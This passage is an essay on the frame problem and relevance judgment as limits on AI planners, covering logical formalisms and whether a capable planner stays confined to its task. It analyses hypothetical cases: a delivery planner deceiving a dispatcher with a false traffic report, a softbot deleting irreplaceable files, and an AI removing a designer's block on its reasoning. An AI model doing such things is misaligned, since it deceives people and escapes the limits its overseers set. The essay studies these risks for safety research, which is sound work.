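# The frame problem and relevance judgment as limits on what a planner must model

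## What a planner models, and what confinement would require

The term "frame problem" refers to two difficulties. In logic, it is the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. Philosophers also use the term for the question of how a mind finds what is relevant without examining everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* presents the philosophical question as a broader version of the logical one, while Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the resemblance superficial. On either view, a system that acts in a world larger than it can represent has to leave most of that world out, and something has to determine which parts are left out.

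How a planner decides what is relevant matters for AI safety. One hope for keeping a very capable AI harmless is to give it a bounded job, such as routing vans or designing a bridge, and rely on it to plan only about that job. Whether this works depends partly on whether a capable system leaves out the rest of the world as irrelevant or takes in any part of it that would help with the job.

### Planning with a partial picture

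A planner is a system that chooses actions by predicting their outcomes and comparing them. A chess program, for example, uses a representation of the board, the pieces and the rules to simulate sequences of moves, evaluates where each sequence leads, and picks one likely to end in checkmate. A system's world model is whatever lets it predict how the world will change, whether a programmer wrote the model by hand or the system learned it from data. The core of such a model is a distribution $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ given the present state $s$ and an action $a$ (notation simplified from Zhu's 2026 *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). A planner chains these predictions over a sequence of actions and adds up how good the resulting states are.

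This method suits chess because the board contains everything relevant. Planning a delivery van's route is a better test. Ten stops can come in 3,628,800 different orders. If each of the ten customers may be at home or out, there are 1,024 combinations of who is home, and pairing these with every route gives about 3.7 billion cases before the planner has considered traffic, weather or a locked gate. Clever search avoids going through the cases one at a time, but each further fact still tends to multiply them. So a planner that left nothing out would never finish a plan. Zhu makes a similar point about models in general (a model of the atmosphere keeps the properties that bear on the forecast). *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) borrows Borges's story of a map as large as the country it depicts, which nobody can use.

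A relevance judgment is a decision about whether to include something in the planner's model. The planner may make it explicitly, or a designer or training process may have built it in. The right judgment depends on the task, even when the action is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot lifting a cup out of a cupboard. When the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, but when it is cleaning, it matters that the shelf beneath the cup is now exposed.

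A planner can also leave out too much. Ho and colleagues imagine someone who wants to pull a coffee table across the living room. This person's mental picture includes the table's movement and omits the couch behind them. The plan works perfectly in the picture, and in the room they stumble over the couch. The authors therefore judge a simplified picture, which they call a construal, by what happens when somebody acts on it in the real task:

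$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

Here $c$ is the set of cause-and-effect relations in the construal, $\pi_c$ is the best plan according to that construal, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well the plan does in the actual world, and $C(c)$ is the mental cost of the construal, which they take to be the number of relations in it. The "value of representation" is $U(\pi_c) - C(c)$. The couch belongs in the construal when avoiding the fall is worth more than the effort of keeping the couch in mind. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the same account to driving. A driver who represents only the car they are overtaking has an easier problem to solve, but may crash into another car in the passing lane.

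### What a system knows, what it plans with and what it plans to change

An AI planner can be narrow or broad in at least three ways, though people often treat them as a single property. Its background knowledge is everything it could draw on, whether or not the current plan uses it. Its task model, which psychologists call a construal, is the part of the world it represents while making a particular plan. Its effect model is what it represents as changeable by its own actions. On a snowy day, a delivery planner's task model should include the weather, but its effect model should not.

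A system can contain a great deal of knowledge and use little of it in planning. Suppose a firm builds its delivery planner on a language model. The system can explain what a dispatcher is, how dispatchers divide parcels among vans, and that a dispatcher near the end of a long shift tends to agree to requests. Each morning it receives a parcel list, a road map and the promised delivery times, and it has to put the stops in order. The simplest way to do this is to treat the parcel list as fixed, like the streets, and use none of the information about dispatchers.

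Suppose the firm's records show that on Fridays the dispatcher sends a second van to the north side at about four. A planner with that regularity in its task model might leave the northern parcels until last because it predicts that the other van will take some of them. It treats the dispatcher like the weather, only as something to predict and plan around. If the dispatcher is also in its effect model, the planner represents that a message reporting heavy traffic would bring the second van at two. It can then compare plans with and without such a message, whether or not the traffic is heavy.

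A planner with wide knowledge can still have a narrow task model, and one with a wide task model can still have a narrow effect model. The reverse does not hold, because a planner cannot plan to change something it does not represent at all.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how a designer might narrow only the effect model. One of its cases is the recommender system, which can score well by making its users' tastes more predictable instead of catering to them. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" when it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action; political beliefs are a likely example. In a causal diagram of an ordinary recommender, a path runs from the recommendation through the user's preferences to the reward, and the system can have an incentive to control the preferences only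 if such a path exists. They remove the path from the training objective by scoring each action on the reward it would earn if the preferences had developed as they would have under some default action. The system can still observe the preferences and respond to them, but by this measure it gains nothing from changing them. The delivery firm could likewise score every plan as though the second van came at its usual time, whatever messages the planner sent.

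The paper acknowledges that under this method the preferences may still shift as a side effect of recommendations aimed at something else. The result is therefore safe only if undirected influence is unlikely to do harm, and the paper calls proving that an open challenge. The designer also has to know beforehand which parts of the world to protect.

Another approach is to narrow the planner's background knowledge. The Future of Humanity Institute's announcement of a technical report by Eric Drexler describes a scheme that separates the capacity to learn from knowledge of any domain, then controls which specialised knowledge a problem-solver receives and retains. This may work for systems with one job, but there is a theoretical obstacle for general ones. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent which does well enough on a sufficiently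 varied set of multi-step goals has an approximate model of its environment encoded in its choices, and that longer goals require a more accurate model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random. Both proofs concern idealised environments, and neither covers a system that can only route vans. They also concern information that an observer could extract from the agent's behaviour, so they don't establish how much of it the agent uses for any one plan.

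Removing a single topic from an otherwise knowledgeable system looks no easier. *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) considers a limit that would stop an AI from modelling some chosen part of reality, so that it might predict everything in the world very well except the contents of your basement. Because most facts are linked to many others, such a system would probably construct something that served the same purpose as a model of the basement without technically being one. Yudkowsky concedes that an imperfect exclusion might be enough in practice. Still, if a capable general planner is going to know about dispatchers anyway, any narrowness in its plans has to come from the task model or the effect model.

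### Confinement

A planner's scope is what its task model and effect model cover, and widening is an increase in scope beyond the planner's assigned domain. A planner meets the condition of confinement if its plans neither rely on nor steer anything outside that domain, even when doing so would improve the outcome.

This definition is demanding. If the firm assigned its planner one van and the parcels in it, the Friday plan already breaks confinement because it relies on the dispatcher's habit, and the traffic message breaks it by steering. The last clause is important because a planner may ignore the dispatcher when the dispatcher could do nothing for it, and there is no reason to expect that planner to stay narrow once circumstances change.

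The domain depends on the assignment, and it can include people. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot whose task is either to fix a faulty machine or to find an engineer and alert them. Finding the engineer is the better plan if the repair looks difficult, but the robot should try the repair if engineers are scarce. The robot's effect model includes the engineer because the task does. Likewise, a delivery planner instructed to report blocked roads would be doing its job when it messaged the dispatcher. It is harder to tell whether something belongs in the domain when the assignment doesn't mention it, and most assignments leave nearly everything unmentioned.

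Confinement is a property of plans, so it does not guarantee that a planner does no damage. A confined route can still send a heavy van past a school at the wrong hour. The definition also does not specify what keeps a plan confined. A planner might never represent the false traffic report, or it might represent it, predict that it would work, and drop it because of a rule against lying. Neither plan steers the dispatcher, but in the second case the planner's scope has already widened and only the rule keeps the plan confined.

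### Two expectations about scope

Some researchers expect relevance judgments to keep a planner's scope limited to its task. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, uses machine translation as his main example. A translation system benefits from knowing chemistry, history and almost anything else people write about, but its job is still to turn one text into another. Drexler also argues that modelling and planning that don't serve the task use up computing resources, so the harder developers optimise a system for a bounded task, the more of this they will trim. Components optimised in this way "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". He leaves open how many tasks resemble translation, and he warns that the same broad understanding could be enormously dangerous in an autonomous corporation seeking unconstrained profit. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*,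 which revisits the argument after the arrival of large language models, he judged that training and prompting help keep such models on their tasks, with a focus that is "flawed, but bounded".

A related argument concerns which traits an AI develops in training. Two AI researchers, Ngo and Yudkowsky, debated this in writing in September 2021. Ngo expected that an AI which answers questions and has little contact with the physical world would lack many of the traits needed to pursue goals there, because those traits would have been of little use in training. For instance, he thought it very hard for an AI to acquire a model of itself by accident.

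The opposite expectation is that a planner will treat anything that helps as relevant. Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that a system could easily stumble into modelling itself, especially if that was even slightly useful for the problems it was trained on. He compared this to building a system that drives red cars. It may never have driven a blue one, but the skill is nearly the same, so a designer can at most hope for a system that is able to drive blue cars but refuses to. On this view, a planner that is good at its assigned domain already has most of the knowledge it needs to plan outside that domain.

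The same disagreement appeared in comments on *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe*, a report on AI systems that could do large-scale scientific research. One commenter argued that a chess program is not dangerous if its optimisation stays within the game, and that research could in principle be similar, with outputs selected for scientific merit rather than for their effects on the world. The respondent agreed that danger may come from AIs that pursue effects in the real world, but argued that it would be extremely hard to confine a science-capable AI in this way. The report's own reasoning also suggests that confinement would be hard, because difficult research involves unforeseen obstacles that a system must be able to overcome to be useful.

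Both camps could accept the formula from Ho and colleagues, if it carries over from people to machines. Under that formula, a planner uses a wider picture of the world only when the benefit outweighs the added effort. Drexler's wording leaves room for this. He allows that a system might perform tasks its developers do not know about, and claims only that these tasks will not be both resource-intensive and irrelevant to its external objectives. Messaging the dispatcher takes few resources and is clearly relevant if it brings the second van early. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often planners could gain something useful with little effort from outside the assigned domain, and whether they can still notice such opportunities after training.

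### What would count for each side

A case can distinguish between the two expectations only if the planner knows about the outside thing, can use it, and would do better by its own measure by using it. Translation is therefore weak evidence. A translator that is scored only on the text gains nothing by influencing the reader, so both expectations predict that it will behave well.

The narrow expectation would gain support if planners regularly left useful outside things alone when no rule forbade using them, and kept doing so as they became more capable and computing became cheaper. Evidence about what a planner represented would be stronger than evidence about what it did, because we can't tell from conduct alone whether it never considered the false traffic report or considered it and decided against it. A general demonstration that the resources a wider model needs grow faster than its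 benefits would also support the narrow expectation.

Evidence for the widening expectation would include planners acting outside their assignments when doing so helped, without having been trained or told to, especially if they did it more as they became more capable. It would be stronger evidence if a planner found a substitute after a designer had closed off one route, because that is the basement problem in practice. Accidental influence would not count, and vague assignments would make weak cases. For example, if a repair robot fetches an engineer without having been told that it may, perhaps it has just understood the job.

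The evidence could also differ between the two models. A planner might come to predict the dispatcher in detail but never plan to influence the dispatcher. That would break confinement as defined here, because the definition is based on what the planner relies on. But fears about powerful AI are mostly about steering, and testing what a planner predicts is a poor way to learn what it will try to change.

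## The frame problem in logic

A programmer who writes a planner's world model in logic has to specify what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Specifying what stays the same takes far more writing.

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, ran into this while designing a program that would choose what to do by proving that a strategy would achieve its goal. They needed a formal language for change, and the one they developed is the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the world at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so the program works with a limited number of facts about it. A fluent is a fact that can differ from one situation to the next, such as whether a parcel is in the van. An action leads from one situation to another, and in the notation now common, $do(a, s)$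 is the situation that results from performing action $a$ in situation $s$. An effect axiom states what an action changes:

$$\text{InVan}(p,\ do(\text{load}(p), s))$$

This means that after someone loads parcel $p$, the parcel is in the van.

McCarthy and Hayes tested their language on an example in which one person looks up another's number in the phone book and then dials it. They wrote axioms for the effects of looking up a number and of dialling it, but still couldn't prove that the two people would end up talking. The axioms didn't rule out that the caller's telephone had disappeared during the lookup. To complete the proof, they had to add an axiom stating that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Such statements are now called frame axioms.

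### Counting what doesn't change

Suppose the delivery planner has 10 actions and 50 fluents. McCarthy and Hayes pointed out that $n$ actions and $m$ fluents might require $mn$ statements about what stays the same, which is 500 here. Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, double the figure because each pair needs one axiom for a true fluent staying true and another for a false fluent staying false. The planner therefore needs up to about $2 \times 10 \times 50 = 1{,}000$ frame axioms. The exact number is somewhat lower, since in a few pairs the action does change the fluent, but an eleventh action would add up to 100 more. Most of these axioms would be obvious. Brachman and Levesque's examples include an object keeping its colour when somebody walks the dog or when Canada elects a new prime minister.

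Listing whole states instead of fluents would be much worse, because the combinations multiply. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, point out that a full table for ten light bulbs would have to describe what flipping one switch does in every configuration of the bulbs. Fifty yes-or-no fluents have over a thousand trillion configurations.

### Inertia as bookkeeping

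Nearly all of the thousand axioms express the same idea, which suggests replacing them with a single rule. Under one such rule, the common-sense law of inertia, a fluent keeps its value unless there is reason to think something changed it. McCarthy and Hayes already suggested a version in which one describes an action by the fluents it changes and presumes that the others stay the same.

STRIPS, a planning system that came out of work on a mobile robot called Shakey, applies the rule by storing the current state of the world as a list of facts and editing that list after each action. Each action has preconditions, a delete list of facts to remove and an add list of facts to insert. Loading a parcel, for instance, requires both the parcel and the van to be at the depot. The action deletes "the parcel is on the depot floor" and adds "the parcel is in the van". Every other fact stays on the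 list because the action does not delete it, so the programmer writes no frame axioms.

This convention has drawbacks. STRIPS requires complete knowledge of the starting state and treats any fact missing from the list as false (the closed-world assumption). The stored model doesn't include actions, so the system can apply them but cannot reason about them. STRIPS also builds inertia into the way the program updates its list, whereas logicians wanted to state it as a principle from which conclusions follow.

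### Why ordinary logic can't state the rule

Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. The law of inertia, however, requires conclusions that can be withdrawn when an exception arises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a red object that normally stays red when moved, but not when it is moved into a pot of paint. If the axioms already entail that moved objects keep their colour, adding the fact about the paint only produces a contradiction. The programmer could write this exception into the rule from the start, but nobody can think of every exception in advance.

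In the late 1970s and 1980s researchers therefore developed nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. McCarthy's version, circumscription, used a predicate for abnormality:

$$\text{Holds}(f, s) \land \neg \text{Ab}(f, a, s) \rightarrow \text{Holds}(f, do(a, s))$$

If fluent $f$ holds in a situation and is not abnormal with respect to action $a$ there, it still holds after $a$. The logic then minimises abnormality by keeping only the models (ways the facts could turn out that are consistent with the axioms) whose set of abnormalities cannot shrink further. A conclusion follows if it is true in every remaining model. This appears to be what the law of inertia requires.

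### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested the approach on a very short story. A person is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. The axioms state that loading makes the gun loaded, that being shot with a loaded gun kills, and that this death is an abnormality with respect to staying alive. Waiting has no listed effects. Anyone reading the story concludes that the person dies, but the logic does not support that conclusion, because two models survive the minimising:

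| Model | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | the person stops being alive at the shot |
| Unintended | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded | alive | the gun stops being loaded during the wait |

In the second model, the gun implausibly becomes unloaded during the wait. The person then survives the shot, so this model also contains only one abnormality. Neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so the logic does not rank the first model above the second. It entails only that the person is either alive or dead at the end of the story.

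Hanks and McDermott explain the result by the order in which one makes assumptions. If one starts from the beginning and assumes at each step that nothing unusual happens, the person dies. One can also start from the end and assume that the person survives the shot as normal. The gun must then have been unloaded during the wait, which is unusual. They found the same failure with two other nonmonotonic logics and with a different formalism for time.

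One early repair, by Yoav Shoham, was to prefer models in which changes happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer here, but Hanks and McDermott noted that if several years had passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues report that researchers later found other examples the repair handles badly. Hanks and McDermott's more basic objection to such repairs was that nonmonotonic logic was supposed to produce sensible conclusions through a simple, general extension of classical logic, but people were now working out which conclusions were sensible and then choosing a preference rule to match. I think this objection is right about the shooting example, where the preferred model is obvious only to someone who already knows how guns behave.

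### Listing every cause of change

In *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, Reiter (1991) returned to classical logic for what the subtitle calls "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)". His method requires the programmer to specify everything that can change each fluent. Part of the idea dates to 1987, when, according to *Monotonic solution of the frame problem*, Andrew Haas proposed stating which actions could have produced a given change. For example, if a robot was holding an object and now isn't, it must have put the object down.

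Brachman and Levesque show how to build Reiter's axioms from ordinary effect axioms. For a fluent $F$, the programmer first gathers every condition under which an action makes $F$ true and calls the result $\gamma_F^{+}(a, s)$. The conditions under which an action makes $F$ false become $\gamma_F^{-}(a, s)$. The programmer then assumes that these lists are complete, so that $F$ never changes in any other way. Provided that no action makes $F$ both true and false, and that actions with different names are different actions, everything combines into one successor state axiom:

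$$F(do(a, s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma_F^{+}(a, s) \lor \big(F(s) \land \neg \gamma_F^{-}(a, s)\big)$$

$F$ is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action didn't make it false. If loading and delivering are the only actions that affect whether a parcel is in the van, the axiom is:

$$\text{InVan}(p, do(a, s)) \leftrightarrow a = \text{load}(p) \lor \big(\text{InVan}(p, s) \land a \neq \text{deliver}(p)\big)$$

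Driving to the next stop is neither loading nor delivering, so the parcel is in the van after the drive if and only if it was there before. The same reasoning applies to every other action, and this one axiom replaces up to 20 frame axioms.

The planner with 10 actions and 50 fluents now needs 50 successor state axioms, one per fluent, and 10 precondition axioms, which state when each action is possible. That makes 60 axioms, plus some routine statements that different action names refer to different actions. Each successor state axiom is also short if few actions affect its fluent, because it mentions only those actions.

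The Yale shooting problem disappears too. Nothing in the story unloads the gun, so its axiom is:

$$\text{Loaded}(do(a, s)) \leftrightarrow a = \text{load} \lor \text{Loaded}(s)$$

Waiting therefore leaves the gun loaded, and the shot is fatal. The model in which the gun unloads itself contradicts the axiom, but only because the programmer left unloading off the list, which amounts to asserting that guns don't unload themselves rather than deriving it. If somebody later introduces an action that unloads the gun, adding its effect to the existing axioms produces a contradiction, and the programmer has to rewrite the axiom. Reiter's method leaves the logic monotonic and moves the handling of exceptions to the person maintaining it.

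*From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) distinguishes the representational frame problem, which successor state axioms solve, from the inferential frame problem, which they leave unsolved. To prove that a parcel loaded at eight is still in the van after 30 further actions, a program using the axiom above applies it once for each action. The proof is simple, but most of its steps only show that an action left the parcel in the van.

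### Indirect effects and endless preconditions

Two related problems concern what goes into the lists. The ramification problem is how to account for an action's indirect effects without writing them all out. For example, driving a van also moves every parcel inside it. It would be more natural to state once that things in a van move with it than to list each parcel's movement separately.

General laws like this raise another difficulty, as an example from Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues shows. A room has two switches, and the light is on exactly when both are up or both are down. Suppose switch A is up, switch B is down and the light is off. Somebody flips A, so both switches are now down and the light should come on. But the law would also be satisfied if B had flipped up by itself and the light had stayed off, and each outcome involves only one change besides the flip of A. The law relates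 the switches to the light but doesn't specify which depends on which. One remedy is to mark the switches as basic fluents, which actions change directly, and the light as a derived fluent. The program first updates the switches and then uses the law to work out the light. This gives the right answer because the programmer supplied the direction of cause and effect.

The qualification problem is that an action's success depends on more conditions than anyone can list. McCarthy and Hayes also noticed this in their telephone example. Someone may have torn the page out of the phone book or inked over the number, the caller may be blind, the phone system may be out of order, and the list could be extended indefinitely. They tentatively suggested a "normally" operator, so that dialling would normally lead to a conversation unless the program had information about an obstacle.

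A precondition axiom avoids the problem by stipulating that its list of conditions is complete. In one of Brachman and Levesque's examples, a robot can pick up an object if and only if it is holding nothing, the object is not too heavy and the robot is next to it. An object nailed to the floor can meet all three conditions. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues argue that this difficulty comes from modeling any situation, rather than from representing actions in particular, because any model leaves out part of the physical world.

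### What someone has to supply first

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical frame problem is more or less solved, and researchers have extended the solutions to cases such as simultaneous actions and continuous change. Reiter qualified his solution with "sometimes" in his subtitle, and that qualification still matters for a planner in an open world. His basic method needs actions with definite effects, so it can't handle a coin toss. The simple version that Brachman and Levesque present also assumes that nobody but the planner acts.

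Suppose that on a Friday the delivery firm's second van meets the first at about four and takes two of its northern parcels. By the axiom above, a parcel leaves the first van only when the planner's own driver delivers it, so the planner can prove that both parcels are still on board. The proof is valid, but its conclusion is false because the programmer left out a cause of change, the transfer of parcels between vans.

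The programmer also has to choose the fluents, and inertia is plausible only for some choices. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this by defining a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes a fact about every particle in the universe, and it is no longer clear that most actions leave most things unchanged. A single short axiom can describe this change for every particle, but nothing in the logic justifies leaving fridgeons out. Finding a justification is part of the philosophers' version of the frame problem.

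The same is true of the dispatcher. If the programmer includes a fluent for the second van's early arrival and lists the traffic message among its causes, the planner can prove that sending the message works. Without that fluent, no proof can refer to the early arrival, and the message changes nothing the planner represents. Reiter's axioms work equally well with either vocabulary, so what the planner can reason about depends on which one the programmer chose.

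## Boundaries drawn by the designer

The programmer of a logical planner can keep it from making plans that involve the dispatcher by leaving the dispatcher out of its vocabulary. A neural network trained on text has no such vocabulary to edit, so designers can limit what it models only by restricting its training or its reasoning. The limits on logical planners are stricter and easier to understand, but they are hard to apply in a world that nobody can list in full.

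### The closed-world assumption

An airline's database lists the flights that exist and leaves out the ones that don't, and people read a missing entry as a "no". Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, turned this habit into a rule of logic. In his example, someone who finds no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103 concludes that the flight does not connect them. Ordinary logic doesn't support that conclusion, because nothing in the database rules the connection out. Reiter called this ordinary reading the open-world assumption. The closed-world assumption adds to the database the negation of every basic fact that the database cannot prove:

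$$DB \cup \{\neg P(c) : DB \nvdash P(c)\}$$

Here $DB$ is the database, $P(c)$ is any basic statement about named objects, and $\nvdash$ means "does not prove".

The rule saves a great deal of writing because false statements far outnumber true ones in most databases. Reiter describes a school database with four teachers and three students, which allows 12 pairings. Four of them are true, and without the rule somebody would have to enter the other eight as false. But the database must be complete, because the program will answer "no" even if nobody has found out whether a certain teacher teaches a certain student. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* discusses the rule and the law of inertia as two kinds of default reasoning.

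Two further assumptions usually go with it. Domain closure is the assumption that the named objects are the only objects:

$$\forall x\,(x = c_1 \lor x = c_2 \lor \dots \lor x = c_n)$$

Reiter builds in domain closure by allowing no objects except those with names. Without it, a program could confirm that every listed flight from Boston to Los Angeles serves a meal and still not know that every flight on the route does, since the list might omit one. The unique names assumption is that different names refer to different objects, so that $c_i \neq c_j$ whenever $i \neq j$. A program needs this assumption to count objects. Airlines violate it when they sell seats on each other's planes, because one plane then flies under two flight numbers and the program counts two flights.

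The closed-world assumption breaks down when someone knows that one of two things is true but not which. Suppose the depot's records show only that a parcel is in van 1 or van 2. Let $P$ mean that it is in van 1 and $Q$ that it is in van 2. The database can't prove $P$, so the rule adds not-$P$. It can't prove $Q$ either, so the rule adds not-$Q$. The database now contains

$$P \lor Q, \quad \neg P, \quad \neg Q$$

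which cannot all be true. Classical logic derives every statement from a contradiction, so the planner could now prove that the parcel is on the moon. Reiter found that a consistent database stays consistent under the rule if it contains only Horn clauses, a restricted form in which no statement offers a choice between positive facts. "All flights from Boston to Los Angeles serve meals" fits this form, and "the parcel is in van 1 or van 2" does not.

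### Objects without names

Domain closure limits a planner to the objects it has names for. The planner builds its actions by filling slots with those names, as in loading parcel 7 or driving to Elm Street. If no name refers to the dispatcher, no plan can include a message to the dispatcher, however much that would help. A faster computer doesn't remove this limit, because it only searches more combinations of the same names.

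The limit requires a restricted language. Reiter left out function symbols, which build descriptions from names, to keep his presentation simple. If a designer adds the function "the person who assigns parcels to", the planner can refer to whoever assigns parcels to van 1, even though nobody listed that person.

Objects missing from the model can still interfere with a plan. Suppose the planner needs an empty loading bay and the second van, which has no name in the model, is parked there. The planner finds no vehicle in the bay and concludes that the bay is free. Its assumptions make this a proof, leaving no uncertainty about the conclusion. Goals that cover every object of a kind can fail in a similar way. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, explain that classical planners turn a goal such as moving all widgets to the warehouse into a separate goal for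 each listed widget. A widget missing from the list stays where it is, but the planner still treats the overall goal as achieved.

This kind of boundary is therefore safe only where somebody can list everything that matters to the job, which is easy for a chessboard but impossible in practice for a city street.

### Complete knowledge of one directory

Golden and colleagues wanted a planner for a softbot, a software robot that carries out tasks by sending commands to a Unix computer. Nobody could list every file on the system in advance, so they gave up the closed-world assumption and had the planner treat a missing fact as unknown rather than false. But then the softbot could never be sure that it had printed every file in a directory, because there might be another it didn't know about.

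Their solution uses the fact that some commands return complete lists. For example, `ls -a` names every file in a directory. After running it, the planner stores the names and records that the list is complete, which the authors call local closed-world information. When the planner later needs to know whether a particular file is in the directory, it first looks for a stored answer. If it finds none but has a record that the list is complete, it concludes that the file isn't there. Without that record, it treats the question as open. Golden and colleagues stress that the softbot gains this knowledge by taking an action and does not assume a closed world. It can have complete information about one directory while knowing very little about the rest of the disk.

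The planner can also lose this knowledge. If it knows the length of every file in a directory and then compresses one of them, it no longer knows all the lengths. Moving a new file into the directory has the same effect until the planner measures that file. The basic scheme assumes that nobody else secretly changes the files, but the working softbot relaxed this assumption by giving its beliefs expiry times.

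In a test on 22 file-handling problems, 13 of which had a solution, the softbot examined 420 plans and executed 55 steps with these records. Without them, it examined 3,707 plans, executed 724 steps and failed to finish eight of the problems within the time limit. Much of the extra work was repeated looking. In a typical file search, the softbot without records listed directories 16 times when it had nothing new to learn. When a goal was impossible, it searched at length for something that would satisfy the goal.

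This planner acquires new names as it works. If it runs `ls -a` in a directory the user never mentioned, the files there become things it can plan about. The designer now sets the boundary by choosing which commands the planner may use to look around, rather than by listing objects. Other researchers also gave up the complete list of objects. Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, consider the open-world assumption generally necessary in most realistic robotics applications. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* presents a way to represent knowledge even when the set of objects is unknown or infinite.

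### Rules about what to leave alone

A designer can restrict what a planner does to things in its model instead of leaving them out. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagine a user who tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90%. The softbot succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. To prevent this, Weld and Etzioni propose two kinds of constraint, "dont-disturb" and "restore".

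A plan satisfies dont-disturb for a condition $C$ if no action in the plan makes any instance of $C$ false:

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta, \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta \text{ for every step } j$$

$W_0$ describes the world at the start, $W_j$ describes it after the $j$th action, and $C\theta$ is the condition applied to particular objects. In the disk example, the condition is that each file either has a copy on tape or still exists. The planner doesn't have to correct violations that existed before it started. A restore constraint is weaker because the condition only has to hold again at the end. For instance, a softbot may decompress old mail to search it, as long as it compresses the mail again afterwards.

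The constraints also differ in whether they take priority over the user's orders. The softbot must refuse an order if the only way to carry it out is to break a dont-disturb constraint, but it may leave a restore constraint unsatisfied if an order requires it.

To enforce dont-disturb, the planner checks the effects of each action before adding it to the plan. Deleting the document `paper.tex` would break the rule if the document isn't on tape. The planner can look for another way to free up space, or it can copy the document to tape before deleting it. Weld and Etzioni chose constraints instead of scoring every outcome partly because a planner that seeks the best outcome may have to examine every possible plan. Their planner accepts any plan that achieves the goal within the rules.

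These rules limit what a plan changes, but they can widen the task model. A softbot told to free disk space now has to represent backup tapes, and it may operate a tape drive it would otherwise have no reason to use. For the delivery firm, a dont-disturb constraint on the second van's timetable would rule out the false traffic report, provided the programmer had listed the report's effect on the timetable. The constraint would not stop the planner from relying on the dispatcher's Friday habit.

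The rules also protect only what the planner represents. Weld and Etzioni assume that the planner has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world, and that each action's description includes everything the action affects. If a document is missing from the model, the planner can delete it along with its directory without detecting any violation. Weld and Etzioni thought the most important question they left open was how to weaken these assumptions. They also had no good way to decide how much of a resource a plan may use up, or when a softbot should stop people from harming themselves. They suspected users would find such interventions extremely annoying.

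### Forbidding a model

These boundaries are harder to draw in learned models. A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, none of which alone represents dispatchers. The designer therefore has no list of concepts to declare complete and no ready-made term for "timetable" to put in a constraint.

An epistemic exclusion, such as the ban on modelling your basement, would have to work without either. *Epistemic exclusion* also covers a milder version, in which the system may model the forbidden part only in a deliberately crude way. An AI could, for example, represent human minds too crudely to work out how to manipulate its programmers.

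Yudkowsky expected such a system to build a substitute for the forbidden model. Suppose the system has to predict your electricity bill, and there is an old freezer in the basement. To predict the bill accurately, the system needs an internal quantity that rises in hot weather and drops when the freezer breaks. That quantity works as a model of the freezer, even if the designer doesn't call it one.

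His second example is a system that is very good at mathematics but never knows or cares whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so a standard check called casting out nines shows that it is divisible by 9. Multiplying 3 by (100 + 10 + 1) also gives 333, so 3 is a factor. To stay ignorant, the system would have to stop using a general method for this one number and avoid noticing the result of an easy multiplication, and this kind of exclusion damages related skills.

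Yudkowsky concedes that an imperfect exclusion might be enough, and this idea has some promise. The delivery firm might be satisfied with a planner that predicts the second van's average arrival time and models the dispatcher in no more detail than that. This planner would still rely on the dispatcher's habits, so it would not meet the strict definition of confinement. But it would be poorly equipped to write a message that works on a tired dispatcher at the end of a shift.

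An exclusion may also not last. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes a very capable AI whose designers have blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences, in case these influence it. The AI notices the block and removes it to find out whether it came from the designers, as it probably did, or from a hostile intelligence that might already have tampered with the AI. The post admits that this is a single scenario open to obvious objections. It requires a system that can edit its own reasoning and that has an unusual worry. A more ordinary problem is that a system built to predict accurately has a reason to investigate any gap it detects. Yudkowsky's definition accounts for this by requiring a system that does not want to fill the gap.

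### AI without models of people

Human minds are the most discussed candidate for exclusion from what a planner models. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant call for more research on AI that has no detailed model of how people think, behave or judge.

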